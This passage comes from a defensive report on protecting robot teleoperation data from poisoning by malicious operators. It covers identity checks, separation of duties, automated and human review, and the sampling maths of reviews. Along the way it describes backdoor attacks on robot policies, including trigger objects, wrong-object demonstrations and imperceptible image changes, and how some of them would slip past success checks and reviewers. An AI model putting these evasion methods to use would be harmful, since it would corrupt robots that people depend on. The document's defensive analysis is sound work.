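Everyday triggers would remove this obstacle. *FlowHijack* proposes ordinary arrangements of a room, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, which could appear by chance in any home without the attacker nearby. But the attacker couldn't control when the trigger appeared, and the buyer's engineers might discover the problem if they left a drawer open during testing. It would also be harder to make all the recordings with that trigger bad, because honest operators leave drawers open too, and their recordings would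 lower $p$ in the training loss.

All of these results come from researchers who attacked policies they had trained themselves. Neither Bühler and Schutera nor Rathbun and colleagues report a case of an operator or supplier poisoning a company's robot data. One precedent that Bühler and Schutera cite comes from outside robotics: text that someone had seeded across the internet compromised the behaviour of Grok, xAI's chatbot. This case supports the general idea that strangers can influence a model through its training data, but it is weak evidence of how paid operators would behave, because they have employers, contracts and wages to lose.

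Companies might also fail to recognise a case, because an operator who deletes a recording may delete the evidence too. A buyer that found a poisoned episode might not disclose it, to protect its customers' confidence. The experiments can show how a policy responds to bad data, but not how often anyone submits it deliberately.

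## Admitting operators and setting up their sessions

A company may not know how many of its operators mean harm, but it can decide whom to admit and what each one can access. It makes most of these decisions before the first recording. It has to verify each operator's identity, test whether they can steer the robot, and set up sessions that let them do little besides steer it.

### Checking who is at the controls

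A document check compares a passport or driving licence with a photo of the applicant. A device check registers the phone, headset or laptop and records its network address, which gives a rough location. Together they show that a real person signed up and that the expected device is in use, apparently in the expected place, but they don't show who is operating the robot in later sessions. To check this, some platforms periodically ask workers for a new photo of their face, which software compares with the one from registration.

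These checks link each recording to one identifiable person, so a company can find everything a saboteur recorded and stop them from returning under another name. They don't reveal intent, and a saboteur with a genuine passport will pass them.

British food-delivery apps have struggled to maintain this link. In account renting, a registered rider passes the checks and then lends the account to somebody else for a fee. The BBC found people selling and renting accounts on social media, according to The Independent's *Food delivery firms urged to conduct checks on all riders*, although all three big apps said riders had to pass background checks. Fortune (2024) reported that a boy named Leo began renting a Deliveroo account at 15, when the minimum age was 18. He had worked for the company for two years when he died on a rented motorbike.

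Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat promised stronger checks after a meeting with ministers in June 2025, according to the UK government's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. Biometric Update reported that Deliveroo said it would check faces daily and Just Eat said it would move from monthly to daily checks. Under a monthly schedule, somebody could rent an account for three weeks without facing a check. Daily checks leave a smaller gap, but the registered person can still pass the check in the morning and then hand over the phone.

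Surprise checks in the middle of a session are harder to evade. Suppose they interrupt a share $c$ of sessions and recognise an impostor with probability $d$. The chance that an impostor gets through $n$ sessions is

$$(1-cd)^n .$$

With a check in one session out of 20 and a 90% chance of recognition, an impostor has about a 16% chance of lasting 40 sessions. That would probably discourage somebody who rents an account to earn a living. But Bühler and Schutera changed a policy's behaviour with three poisoned episodes, though these were edited, and three episodes fit into one session. An impostor has a 95.5% chance of getting through a single session. If the account's owner stays in the same room to answer the checks, $d$ is close to zero and the checks will rarely catch the impostor.

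### Workers who were not where they seemed to be

U.S. prosecutions show how people defeat location and device checks. North Korean IT workers posed as Americans to get remote jobs, with help from accomplices in the United States. One group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026).

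The employers posted laptops to what they believed were the workers' homes. At least five accomplices hosted hundreds of these computers and connected them to hardware that let somebody abroad use the keyboard, screen and mouse. Each employer therefore saw its own laptop connecting from an American address. In a separate case, a man in Nashville installed remote desktop software on the laptops, so that a worker in China appeared to be at the Nashville man's house. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, from May 2026, reports that he was paid $15,100. A man from Kyiv sold stolen identities to North Korean workers, who used them at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

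These tricks would need changes to work for teleoperation. A phone or headset senses its own movement, so an accomplice can't control it from abroad through a keyboard and mouse. But the operator could take the headset to another country and route its traffic through a computer at the registered address. Extra delay would not reliably reveal this, because RoboTurk's Californian users could steer arms simulated in China. An operator with programming skills might also replace the headset with software that sends the same messages. This would be harder if the headset signed every message with a built-in secret key.

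The cases are better evidence that impostors can get hired than that they would commit sabotage. The schemes earned wages for the North Korean government, and the Justice Department describes data theft and extortion, but no poisoned training data. One accomplice accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, so a false employee can reach sensitive technical material.

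The May 2026 cases also include an intermediary, Erick Prince, who used his company, Taggcar, to supply "certified" IT workers he knew were abroad and using false or stolen identities. A robot company that buys from a data supplier, which may itself recruit through a staffing firm, relies on the same kind of assurance. It would be sensible for the buyer to check the identities of a few randomly chosen operators itself, by video call during a session.

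### One person with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person or group acts through many false or borrowed accounts. This is easy in picture labelling, where a script can answer for every account at once. Steering a real robot takes a person's full attention, so five accounts don't give a saboteur five times as many hours. But they let the saboteur continue after losing one account, and they split the saboteur's recordings among several apparent contributors. If 54 accounts contribute equally and one person controls five, that person supplies about 9% of the data, though each account appears to supply just under 2%. Zhou and colleagues used a similar share, 10%, in their hand-steered attack.

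A saboteur would have to steer five times as long as everyone else to do this, or recruit helpers. The risk is greater in simulation because a program might do the steering.

A supplier can compare each new applicant's face with those of all registered operators, and look for operator accounts that share a device or a bank account. Shared devices are often innocent, as when two sisters use one phone. Face comparison catches one person who signs up repeatedly with forged documents, but not several real people who sign up and follow the same person's orders.

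### Screening and skill tests

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts employees, contractors and business partners as possible insider threats, so its advice covers both operators and data suppliers. In *Human Resources’ Role in Preventing Insider Threats* (2024), CISA recommends that employers verify an applicant's CV, contact references, and check for relevant crimes, past violence and policy breaches. It also warns them to respect privacy law and state "ban the box" laws, which protect applicants with convictions from automatic rejection.

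This kind of screening suits a salaried operator better than a volunteer who steers a robot for one afternoon. It also can't detect a grudge that develops after hiring.

The next hurdle is usually a test of skill. The operator picks up some objects, perhaps under supervision, and the supplier rejects people who drop too many. Let $m$ be the share of applicants who mean harm, and let $q_m$ and $q_h$ be the pass rates of malicious and honest applicants. The malicious share of those who pass is

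$$\frac{m\,q_m}{m\,q_m+(1-m)\,q_h}.$$

If malicious and honest applicants pass the test at the same rate, the malicious share of those admitted stays at $m$. A determined saboteur might practise more than an ordinary applicant, in which case the test slightly raises that share. In an invented but plausible example where 1% of applicants are malicious, and 90% of them pass compared with 60% of honest applicants, the malicious share rises to 1.5%.

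Operators who pass may also make more dangerous saboteurs. OpenVLA seldom completed the knife attack that Zhou and colleagues tested, and more skilled demonstrations would probably have taught it the attack better.

A test can still make Sybil attacks harder. If each account requires a supervised hour, like the one in RoboTurk's real-robot study, opening five accounts takes five hours and gives staff repeated chances to recognise the same person. The supplier should check the applicant's face during the test itself, because otherwise a skilled friend could take it for them.

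### Taking everything but the steering away from the operator

Security specialists limit what an insider can do through least privilege, which means giving people only the access their job requires, and separation of duties, which means dividing a job so that nobody can complete a harmful act alone. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a manual for employers, combines the two in one of its 22 best practices. An operator has to control the arm, but a supplier can give nearly everything else to software or other people.

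Random task assignment stops operators from choosing which situations they record. RoboTurk left operators little of this choice in 2019. The website sent each user to a robot and its task, and in the search task the system picked the type of object at random. For the stacking task, Mandlekar and colleagues drew ten objects from a collection of 28 bowls and 12 cups. They wanted variety, but random assignment also makes poisoning harder, because an operator who could choose freely could record every example of one rare task.

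The software should deliberately give the rarest tasks to different people, because random assignment alone might give one person both recordings of a task that has only two. It should also limit how often operators can decline a task, since someone who can skip freely will eventually get the one they want.

If somebody else resets the scene, the operator can no longer plant an object or arrange the table. At Encord the same person often operates the robot and resets the scene. A Los Angeles Times reporter watched an operator scatter batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, walk back to the controls and make the robot tidy them up. Fernando Flores, who pours coffee there, also moves the mug and changes what is on the counter to create new challenges. This adds variety, but an operator with this freedom could place a trigger object, as in the attack by Zhou and colleagues. Software should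 also return the arm to a position that the operator doesn't choose, because the starting-position attack requires control of that position.

The person who resets the scene can still plant a trigger, but needs an operator's help to record a bad movement with it. But a remote operator could get around the rule, for example by using the robot to turn a cup upside down before starting the task. Comparing the scene at the start of the task with a photograph taken after the reset would expose this.

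Adding a person to do resets need not double the wage bill. If a reset takes 30 seconds and a demonstration takes about three minutes, as in RoboTurk's real-robot study, one person could in theory handle resets for seven arms, though in practice some operators would have to wait.

The task system should supply the written instruction so that an operator can't add a trigger word like the one Bühler and Schutera used. An operator could still pick up the wrong object and report success, so another person or a sensor has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Operators should be able to flag a spoiled attempt but not delete it.

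Finally, recordings should go straight from the robot's computer to storage where the operator can add files but not change them. In the 2019 study, the group ran the teleoperation servers on machines near the robots to reduce delay. This also helps security, because the recording does not have to pass through the operator's phone. The operator cannot edit the images and actions later, and so cannot carry out most of the published attacks.

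A supplier that locks operators out of the recordings but lets every engineer edit them is still exposed to tampering by its own staff, who can do more harm than the operators. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that a revised CISA guide, released in September 2026, warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. That warning applies most directly to whoever administers the storage. Infosecurity Magazine describes the new AI material more narrowly, as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive.

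Even with these measures, the operator still controls how the arm moves and can complete a task while setting every cup down too close to the edge.

### Why speed limits protect the robot but not the data

Robot controllers can limit speed, force and the space in which the arm may move. If the operator asks for velocity $v$ and the limit is $v_{\max}$, a simple controller sends the arm

$$v_{\text{sent}}=v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_{\max}}{\lVert v\rVert}\right),$$

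which keeps the direction and reduces the speed. A force limit stops the arm when it presses too hard, and a workspace limit keeps the gripper inside an invisible box. RoboTurk also filtered out rapid changes in the operator's commands, to keep control smooth despite network delays. These measures take away the power to smash the arm into the table or hit a bystander.

Each limit applies to a movement regardless of the task, so a robot that carefully moves the wrong object, as in the attack by Zhou and colleagues, would probably stay within all of them. The limits would exclude some violent or erratic recordings, but an engineer would probably have noticed those anyway.

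Limits can create a new problem if the dataset stores the operator's command $v$ instead of the limited command $v_{\text{sent}}$. If an operator commanded a violent thrust and the controller slowed it down, the dataset would pair video of a gentle movement with a violent recorded action. A policy trained on the commands might reproduce the thrust on a robot with looser limits. This is a possible weakness, but no one is known to have exploited it. Recording both values makes the difference easy to find.

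### A supervised site or a home

The usual argument for remote work is that operators in countries with lower wages could, in theory, do a task for a fraction of the American price. Companies have started to try this. The Los Angeles Times reports that Gatsby, a robot cleaning service in San Francisco, used an operator in Mexico to clean an American home.

Supervision looks affordable at the top of the market. Encord's top price is $1,000 for an hour of data. Paying an assistant $20 an hour to reset scenes would add 2% to that price if an hour of data took one hour of work, and 10% if it took five. A supplier that competes by paying operators less than $2 an hour could less easily afford supervision, though its supervisors would presumably cost less too.

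Diversity is a limited argument for remote work, because the variety of scenery in the data depends on where the robots are. Recording real homes, for example, requires putting robots in them. RoboTurk's 54 users connected from many places and brought different ways of solving the tasks, but all the recordings showed the same three robots and their work tables. A supplier could therefore bring its operators into one building without losing any variety of scenery.

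Operators working at home can lend their accounts or let somebody else steer, with no colleague there to notice. According to Security Today, the revised CISA guide also identifies home internet connections, company equipment and extra digital storage as risks of remote work. A supervised site makes impersonation much harder, but it puts the operator within reach of the objects, the arm and perhaps the computers, which makes physical triggers easier to plant.

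The safest arrangement is probably a supervised room where operators control robots at another site, roughly as Astro Robotics does in Manila. Someone can check operators' identities at the door, and the operators cannot physically touch the robots. The riskiest arrangement is a robot in the operator's own home, where one unsupervised person may arrange the scene, steer the arm and handle the computer that stores the recording.

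### Grievances, surveillance and privacy

Most of these controls assume that some operators already mean harm. Employers can also try to avoid giving operators a reason to cause it. CISA advises employers to address grievances and to give staff and managers ways to share concerns. In teleoperation, disputes over pay for rejected recordings seem an obvious place to start. Operators have less cause for resentment if they can see why a recording was rejected and appeal to a person.

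Operator departures need particular care. CISA advises employers to treat the departing person with dignity and to have a plan for ending their physical and digital access. For an operator, that means closing the account and recovering the headset on the same day. A slow response leaves a lot of data to recheck. Security Today reports that, according to research cited by CISA, insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain. A full-time operator could spend more than 400 hours at the controls in that time.

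The main objection to stricter checks is that they subject badly paid people to constant surveillance. A daily face check produces hundreds of pictures a year, and if they are stolen, a worker can't change their face as they would a password. The software can also reject the right person. If it does so once in 100 checks, someone who works 250 days a year will be locked out two or three times a year and may lose a day's pay each time. A supplier can reduce these harms by deleting each picture after the comparison, having a person review rejections quickly and paying for the lost time. The original face record could still leak for as long as the company keeps it.

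Cameras that run all day in a worker's home are harder to justify, because they also record the family. A few surprise checks would give much of the same protection against account renting.

Some workers also have a right to send a substitute. Personnel Today reports that the British Home Office calls substitution a legitimate part of self-employment, though it says a minority of riders have used it to avoid right-to-work checks. A ban on sharing would remove that right. Deliveroo instead lets riders register their substitutes, and robot companies could do the same by giving each substitute a separate operator number. The buyer needs to know which recordings came from the same person, but it doesn't need the person's name, which the supplier can keep.

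Surveillance could also cause the resentment it is supposed to detect. CISA recommends establishing how employees normally behave and watching for significant changes. Its warning signs include conflicts with colleagues and financial stress, and many honest people on low wages would show at least one of these. A supplier that treated such signs as evidence of sabotage would accuse far more innocent operators than guilty ones, and might give some of the innocent ones a grudge.

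Separation of duties avoids much of this conflict. Random task assignment, a fixed starting position and locked storage require no information about an operator's face, home or finances. It makes sense to put these measures in place first and reserve more intrusive checks for operators whose work still gives them unusual power over the data.

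## Inspecting recorded demonstrations

An operator with no access to the files can still steer the arm badly, so somebody has to inspect the recordings before training. *PUPPET* (2026), a paper about a teleoperation platform, notes that there is no established standard for validating teleoperated data, and the platform's developers wrote their own rules.

It makes sense to start with automated checks, because software can go through every file, while a person takes about as long to watch an episode as the operator took to record it. Episodes that fail a check should be quarantined with the operator's number attached, since deleting them would destroy evidence.

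### Missing data and frozen cameras

The first checks establish whether a recording is complete. As soon as a trial ends, *PUPPET*'s software marks the recording for review if more than half the samples in a required data stream are missing or if the timestamps jump by more than a second. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), which describes a policy pre-trained on 10,000 hours of robot recordings, treats gaps of up to 14 frames in the non-image data as repairable and rejects longer ones. It also checks for stretches in which nothing moves. *Green-VLA* (2026) describes filters for episodes that are too short or suspiciously long, and for odd patterns of opening and closing the gripper.

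Such checks would probably catch Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, in which the camera image never changes. They would miss the hand-steered demonstrations in which Zhou and colleagues had the robot pick up the wrong object, because nothing is wrong with the files themselves.

Most faults that these checks find are presumably accidental. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, includes an audit of about 10,200 hours of recordings, in which automatic checks flagged 1.3% of the frames. When faults are this common, a single flag is weak evidence of sabotage.

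### Movements that don't add up

The joint angles of a robot arm determine where its gripper is. Engineers can therefore calculate the gripper's position from the recorded joint angles $q_t$, a calculation called forward kinematics (FK), and compare the result with the recorded position $x_t$. The test in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* allows a difference of 2° in orientation and 1 cm in position:

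$$\lVert x_t-\mathrm{FK}(q_t)\rVert\le 1\text{ cm}.$$

*Magic-W0* (2026) lists checks for dark or blurred video and for sudden spikes in the signals, but not the full forward-kinematics comparison.

Engineers can also test whether the arm moved as the recorded actions commanded. *UniWAM* (2026) smooths the records of the actions and the arm's motion and estimates the time offset between them. It then computes a score from the step-to-step changes and rejects episodes that score too low. Such a test might catch the tampering by Guo and colleagues.

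Someone who rewrites both the joint angles and the actions can keep them consistent with each other, but they will no longer match the video. *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that would expose this. The team replays every demonstration on a real robot and draws the gripper's recorded path over the camera image to see whether the two line up. Replaying 1,000 episodes as long as RoboTurk's average on real arms would take about 52 hours of robot time.

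None of these tests can catch a bad movement that the operator really performed. Simpler tests of speed and reach can't either, and they can also miss movements that were edited afterward. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) kept its altered movements physically executable, so a test of the arm's physical limits would have passed them.

### Did the task succeed?

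A success check removes failed attempts, including all the wrong-object demonstrations by Zhou and colleagues. For some tasks, a simple sensor can check for success, such as a scale under the box the robot is meant to fill. For others, robotics teams increasingly show the recording to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, and ask it whether the robot succeeded.

These models make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and five models built specifically to detect robot failures all scored lower. No model scored above 0.60 on delicate assembly tasks, where success can depend on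 whether a peg has gone all the way in.

The models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. This would help a saboteur, who can fail the task in a way that is hard to see. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a more obvious error, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the top score for opening a drawer even though the drawer had stayed shut.

*VLAW* (2026) reports far fewer false successes when the model's probability for "yes" has to exceed 0.8, although a strict threshold also rejects good recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the part that decides the outcome, which raised the best model's score from 0.773 to 0.797. The change corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct answers wrong. For assembly, force sensor data might work better. Four of the 14 sources include force or sound recordings, but the models in the test were given only images.

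In two of the sources in *FailBench*, people controlling the robot arm made mistakes on purpose. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one source and 0.67 on the other. The people making these mistakes had no reason to hide them, so a saboteur's failures could be harder to spot.

### Tasks completed dangerously

A perfect success detector would still miss a robot that swings a knife past somebody's hand on the way to the drawer. Let $s_t$ be the situation at time $t$, and let $T$ be the end of the episode. A typical success check asks only whether the final situation $s_T$ meets the goal. Safety is a condition on every moment:

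$$s_T \text{ meets the goal}\quad\text{and}\quad s_t \text{ breaks no safety rule for any } t\le T .$$

The final state of a demonstration can meet the task's goal and still be dangerous, for example if a cup is on the right shelf but hangs over the edge.

A demonstration labeled successful may still have broken a safety requirement. When trained policies were tested on *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot safety, about 70% of successful attempts did so. *SafeManip* (2026) reports violations in 29% to 42% of all attempts on one set of simulated household tasks, depending on the policy, and in 3% to 27% on another. Some of these violations occurred in successful attempts. Human operators are probably more careful than these policies, so the rates don't apply directly to demonstrations.

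*MANIGUARD* (2026) counts safe successes separately from successes overall. A supplier could do the same with software that applies rules about how close the gripper may come to a person or how far a cup must be from the edge. The software would catch only the dangers those rules cover.

### Comparing the instruction with the action

If the task system supplies the instruction, software can check that the stored text matches the original word for word. This would catch the trigger word in Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, unless the person who added it could also change the original.

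Checking whether the robot followed the instruction is harder. A model or a person can describe the video without seeing the instruction, and the description can then be compared with the instruction. The instruction is hidden because a reviewer who first reads "put the soup in the basket" may see what they expect. A good description would show that the robot used the wrong object, but not that it handled the right object badly. Models may also get the description wrong. The 13 models in *FailBench* averaged only 0.61 on one source, which consists of edited recordings in which the arm acts on the wrong object or leaves it in the wrong place.

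Automatic descriptions can also hide the fact that an operator ignored the instruction. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the stages of its long tasks. If a company replaced the assigned instruction with a description of what the robot did, a recording in which the operator handled the wrong object would become a correct demonstration of a different task. This might prevent the harm from the attack by Zhou and colleagues, but the company should keep both texts so that it can still find the mismatch.

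### Watching the video

Hou and colleagues describe an unusually thorough review of their dataset of about 310,000 recordings from two-armed robots. At the end of each day, staff checked a random sample and reported any problems to the operators. Quality-control staff then watched every remaining video, frame by frame or in slow motion where necessary, and noted the time of each fault. The recordings average about 12 seconds and total a little over 1,000 hours, so watching them all at normal speed would take one person about six months of full-time work.

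The staff looked for 12 kinds of fault, including collisions, excessive speed, needless detours, failed placements and objects knocked out of position. These checks would catch much crude sabotage. The list doesn't specifically include picking up the wrong object, though an inspector would probably notice. Hou and colleagues attribute poor recordings to tiredness, distraction and inconsistent habits, and do not discuss sabotage.

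A video reviewer would probably miss a strange box in the background if the robot did its task correctly. An unusual starting position is also easy to overlook, but software can find it in the joint readings.

Innocent mistakes also make inspection harder. A worker at Objectways told the Los Angeles Times that staff sometimes delete 150 or 200 videos because of "silly errors".

Daily feedback helps honest operators improve, but a saboteur can also learn from it what the inspectors notice. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) gave feedback immediately after each episode, based on stalls, jerky movement and how close the joints came to their limits. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received the feedback improved fastest. The result is plausible, but one person's progress is weak evidence. A supplier could give detailed feedback about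 clumsiness without revealing its checks for sabotage.

### What interaction logs reveal

An interaction log records how somebody works as well as what they produce. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, logged clicks, typing, scrolling and pauses while Mechanical Turk workers picked out nouns, tagged pictures and answered questions about a text. In the picture-tagging task, two raters judged 17 of 114 submissions to be clear cheating. A model that used only the time spent and the number of different characters typed classified 93.0% of the submissions correctly.

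This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that called everybody honest would have been right 85% of the time. The cheating was also mostly lazy. Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked some workers to act as "clever cheaters" who do as little as possible without getting caught, but many of them submitted acceptable tags. The researchers merged them with the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether logs can be used to detect somebody who is trying to hide.

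In the noun task, adding the worker's identity to the model raised the correlation between predicted and true scores from 0.33 to 0.89, because each worker's quality was fairly steady. A saboteur's quality would be less predictable. In *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues later used similar logs to predict the accuracy of both labels and workers, also with the aim of finding poor work.

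*PUPPET* logs the commanded velocities, the gripper's state and the tracked positions of the robot and the object, and its checks also cover interventions by a technician. A supplier could also log skipped tasks, deleted attempts and the operator's hand movements. An operator who drops a cup by accident will often lunge after it or pause, while one who drops it on purpose may open the gripper calmly and carry on. The lack of a reaction is a plausible sign of intent, but researchers would have to test it, and tired operators may not react to accidents either.

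Effort logs are less useful in teleoperation than in image labeling, where they can be used to catch labelers who skip the work. A malicious operator has to steer the robot through every harmful episode, and may do it very carefully, so their effort can look normal in the logs.

### Automatic quality scores

Researchers have also developed scores that rank demonstrations by how useful they are for training. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, start from the idea that good data contain varied actions, but that each action is predictable from what the robot senses. Mutual information combines the two:

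$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S).$$

$H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are overall. $H(A\mid S)$ measures how uncertain the action remains once the robot's situation $S$ is known.

Their method, DemInf, first compresses each situation and action into a short list of numbers. For each recorded moment, it finds the moments that are most similar in both situation and action, and uses the distance to the $k$-th of them as a radius. It then counts how many moments lie within that radius by situation alone, $n_s$, and by action alone, $n_a$. Apart from constants, the score is

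$$-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1),$$

where $\psi$ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. If operators do many different things in similar situations, $n_s$ is large and the score falls. If they do the same thing whatever the situation, $n_a$ is large and the score also falls. An episode's score is the average over its moments.

Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on two tasks with a real robot arm, for which an operator made half the demonstrations badly on purpose by dropping objects, taking long routes or moving jerkily. On the dish-rack task, DemInf separated good demonstrations from bad as well as the human labels did. It also ranked recordings from RoboCrowd's volunteers more consistently than competing methods, judged against human quality labels.

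The bad recordings were also much longer than the good ones, and nobody had tried to disguise them. DemInf assumes that every demonstration succeeds, and Hejna and colleagues warn that it can favour long pauses because they are predictable. A backdoor might score well for the same reason. If every recording with a certain box on the table shows the same smooth movement towards the box, the action is very easy to predict from the situation.

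*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) shows that a score can be badly wrong. Bedi simulated a robot that carries an object to a goal and corrupted 40% of the demonstrations. In some datasets, the corrupted demonstrations had subtle faults such as shaky movement or an early end. In others, the gripper opened too soon and dropped the object. The table shows three of the seven scores. The detection figures give the chance that a clean demonstration scores higher than a faulty one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the success rate of a policy trained on the data selected using each score.

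| Method of filtering | Detection, subtle faults | Detection, early release | Policy success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in the actions (isolation forest) | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Distance to similar demonstrations, including where the arm went | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| No filtering | – | – | 36.0% |
| Perfect filtering | – | – | 62.7% |

The smoothness score ranked most of the demonstrations in which the robot dropped the object above the clean ones. Using the best scoring method improved the policy but left much of the damage. Bedi says it recovered a third of the loss, but the figures in the table come to 45%. The policy results are averages of only three training runs, so the drop below 36.0% for smoothness could be chance.

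A success check would have removed every early release, since the object never reached the goal. A demonstration that succeeds by a dangerous route would be harder to catch, and Bedi did not test this. Real sabotage would probably affect far less than 40% of the data, which might make odd recordings easier to find because fewer others would resemble them.

Filtering demonstrations by smoothness can help with ordinary data. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports a 16% improvement on a difficult two-armed task after using a smoothness score to cut 300 demonstrations to 50. The score detects beginners because they move jerkily, so it would miss a skilled saboteur. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a newer score that ranked demonstrations better than DemInf on two simulated tasks, but it is also meant for data from non-experts.

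None of these studies tested a score against someone who knew about it and tried to keep it high while doing harm. For now, a high score is poor evidence of a contributor's good intentions, even though it is good evidence of skill.

### How much a random sample finds

Few suppliers will want to watch everything. Suppose an operator submits 1,000 episodes and $h$ of them are harmful. Software independently selects each episode for review with probability $f$, and a reviewer recognises a harmful episode with probability $r$. The chance of finding at least one is

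$$1-(1-fr)^h .$$

With 10 harmful episodes, this gives:

| Share reviewed | Reviewers recognise every harmful episode | Reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 22% |
| 20% | 89% | 65% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 94% |

At RoboTurk's average length, a 5% sample takes about two and a half hours to watch and a 20% sample about ten.

Suppose a set of 1,000 episodes includes ten harmful ones from the same operator. If reviewers watch 20% of the set and recognise half of the harmful episodes they see, they will find one of the ten on average and miss the other nine. A confirmed case should therefore lead to a review of everything that operator has recorded. The supplier needs to confirm the case first because, if reviewers also wrongly flag 2% of the honest episodes they watch, they will raise about four false alarms for each real discovery.

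Bühler and Schutera used only three harmful episodes. With that number, reviewers who recognise half of the harmful episodes they watch would miss all three one time in eight, even if they watched every recording. At that point, improving recognition is more useful than reviewing more.

### Aiming the review at risk

A supplier can also direct reviewers to the episodes where harm is most likely or would be most serious. These include episodes that show a rare task recorded by only one or two people, contain an unexpected object, start from an unusual position, or get conflicting results from the automatic checks.

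If ten of a supplier's 1,000 episodes are harmful and reviewers recognise half of the harmful episodes they watch, watching a random 200 gives a 65% chance of finding at least one. The supplier could instead watch 100 episodes selected by its risk rules and a random 100 from the other 900. That raises the chance to about 98% if five of the harmful episodes are in the risk-selected group, but lowers it to about 44% if none are.

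A saboteur who learns how the risky group is chosen can stay out of it, so some recordings should still be picked for review at random. Software should make the random selection after the operator has submitted the recordings.

### Testing the reviewers

The recognition rate of one half is an assumption. Navasardyan and colleagues measured how well models judge success, but there seems to be no published figure for how often human reviewers notice deliberately harmful demonstrations. A supplier can measure this rate by mixing known harmful episodes into the recordings that reviewers see. Crowdsourcing companies similarly give workers hidden test tasks, but this method tests the reviewers.

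To test its reviewers, the supplier would first copy a batch of recordings into quarantine, where no training program can read them. A trusted operator records test episodes with safe props, such as a plastic knife, and the supplier adds them to the batch under invented operator numbers. Reviewers then inspect the batch as usual. Afterwards, somebody counts how many test episodes they caught, removes every test episode and confirms that the number removed matches the number added, because any left behind would poison the supplier's own data.

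If reviewers find $k$ of $K$ test episodes, the estimate of $r$ is $k/K$. Small tests give imprecise estimates. Finding 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%, and finding 20 out of 40 narrows the range to about 35% to 65%. The supplier should calculate separate rates for wrong objects, dangerous routes and bad placements, because reviewers may be excellent at finding one kind and miss nearly all of another. The fraction of honest episodes in the batch that reviewers flag gives the false alarm rate.

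Test episodes must look like ordinary work. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that when researchers construct failures artificially, a model can score well by recognising traces of how they were made. Reviewers could likewise pick out test episodes if they all had unusual lighting or the same operator's style. Even a well-designed test may overstate how well reviewers detect malicious demonstrations, since it contains only the tricks that the supplier has thought of.

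### Changes too small to see

Reviewers can't detect an attack by watching the video, however carefully, when the harm is in image details that people can't perceive, as in the attack by Rathbun and colleagues. The video shows a robot completing the right task safely, so it passes the checks on success, instruction and movement. The attack that Kalra and colleagues tested poses a similar problem, though a reviewer who looks for its small marks may see them. Tests for blur and darkness are too coarse to detect either attack.

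A better defence is to make later changes detectable. The robot's computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of each recording as soon as it ends, and sign it with a secret key. If anyone changes even one pixel afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. The supplier's staff must not have access to the key, or they could edit the file and sign it again. A buyer could also receive a copy directly from the robot and compare it with the supplier's version. Both methods show only that a recording is unchanged. They would also flag harmless edits, such as cropping or blurring a face, so the supplier should keep the original and a list of the changes.

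### Who inspects the inspectors?

A reviewer may be tired or may be friends with the operator. A reviewer who is working with an operator can accept that operator's recordings however dangerous they look. Assigning recordings at random limits this, because with 20 reviewers, a dishonest one sees about 5% of any operator's recordings. Hiding the operator's name also makes it harder for the reviewer to pick out an accomplice's recordings. Another person should recheck a sample of the recordings each reviewer accepted, and reviewers should not be able to edit or delete files.

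The supplier itself has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the hours it accepts. Its managers might prefer lenient reviewers even if they have no wish to harm the robot. The buyer is harmed by a bad policy, so it has the best reason to look closely. It could choose its own random sample to review and ask the supplier to include test episodes that only the buyer can identify. The buyer's staff can also be careless or dishonest, but a saboteur would have to get past reviewers at both companies.

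## Testing and comparing operators

A supplier can assess an operator by assigning tasks with a known correct result, or by comparing the operator's work with other people's work on the same task. Both methods help the supplier judge the person, whereas a reviewer's rejection only identifies one bad recording. Companies that buy labels for pictures and text use both, and researchers have studied how well these methods hold up against dishonest workers. Most of this research deals with workers who choose an answer from a short list, so it applies better to the people who accept or reject demonstrations than to the people who record them.

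### Hidden test tasks in labelling

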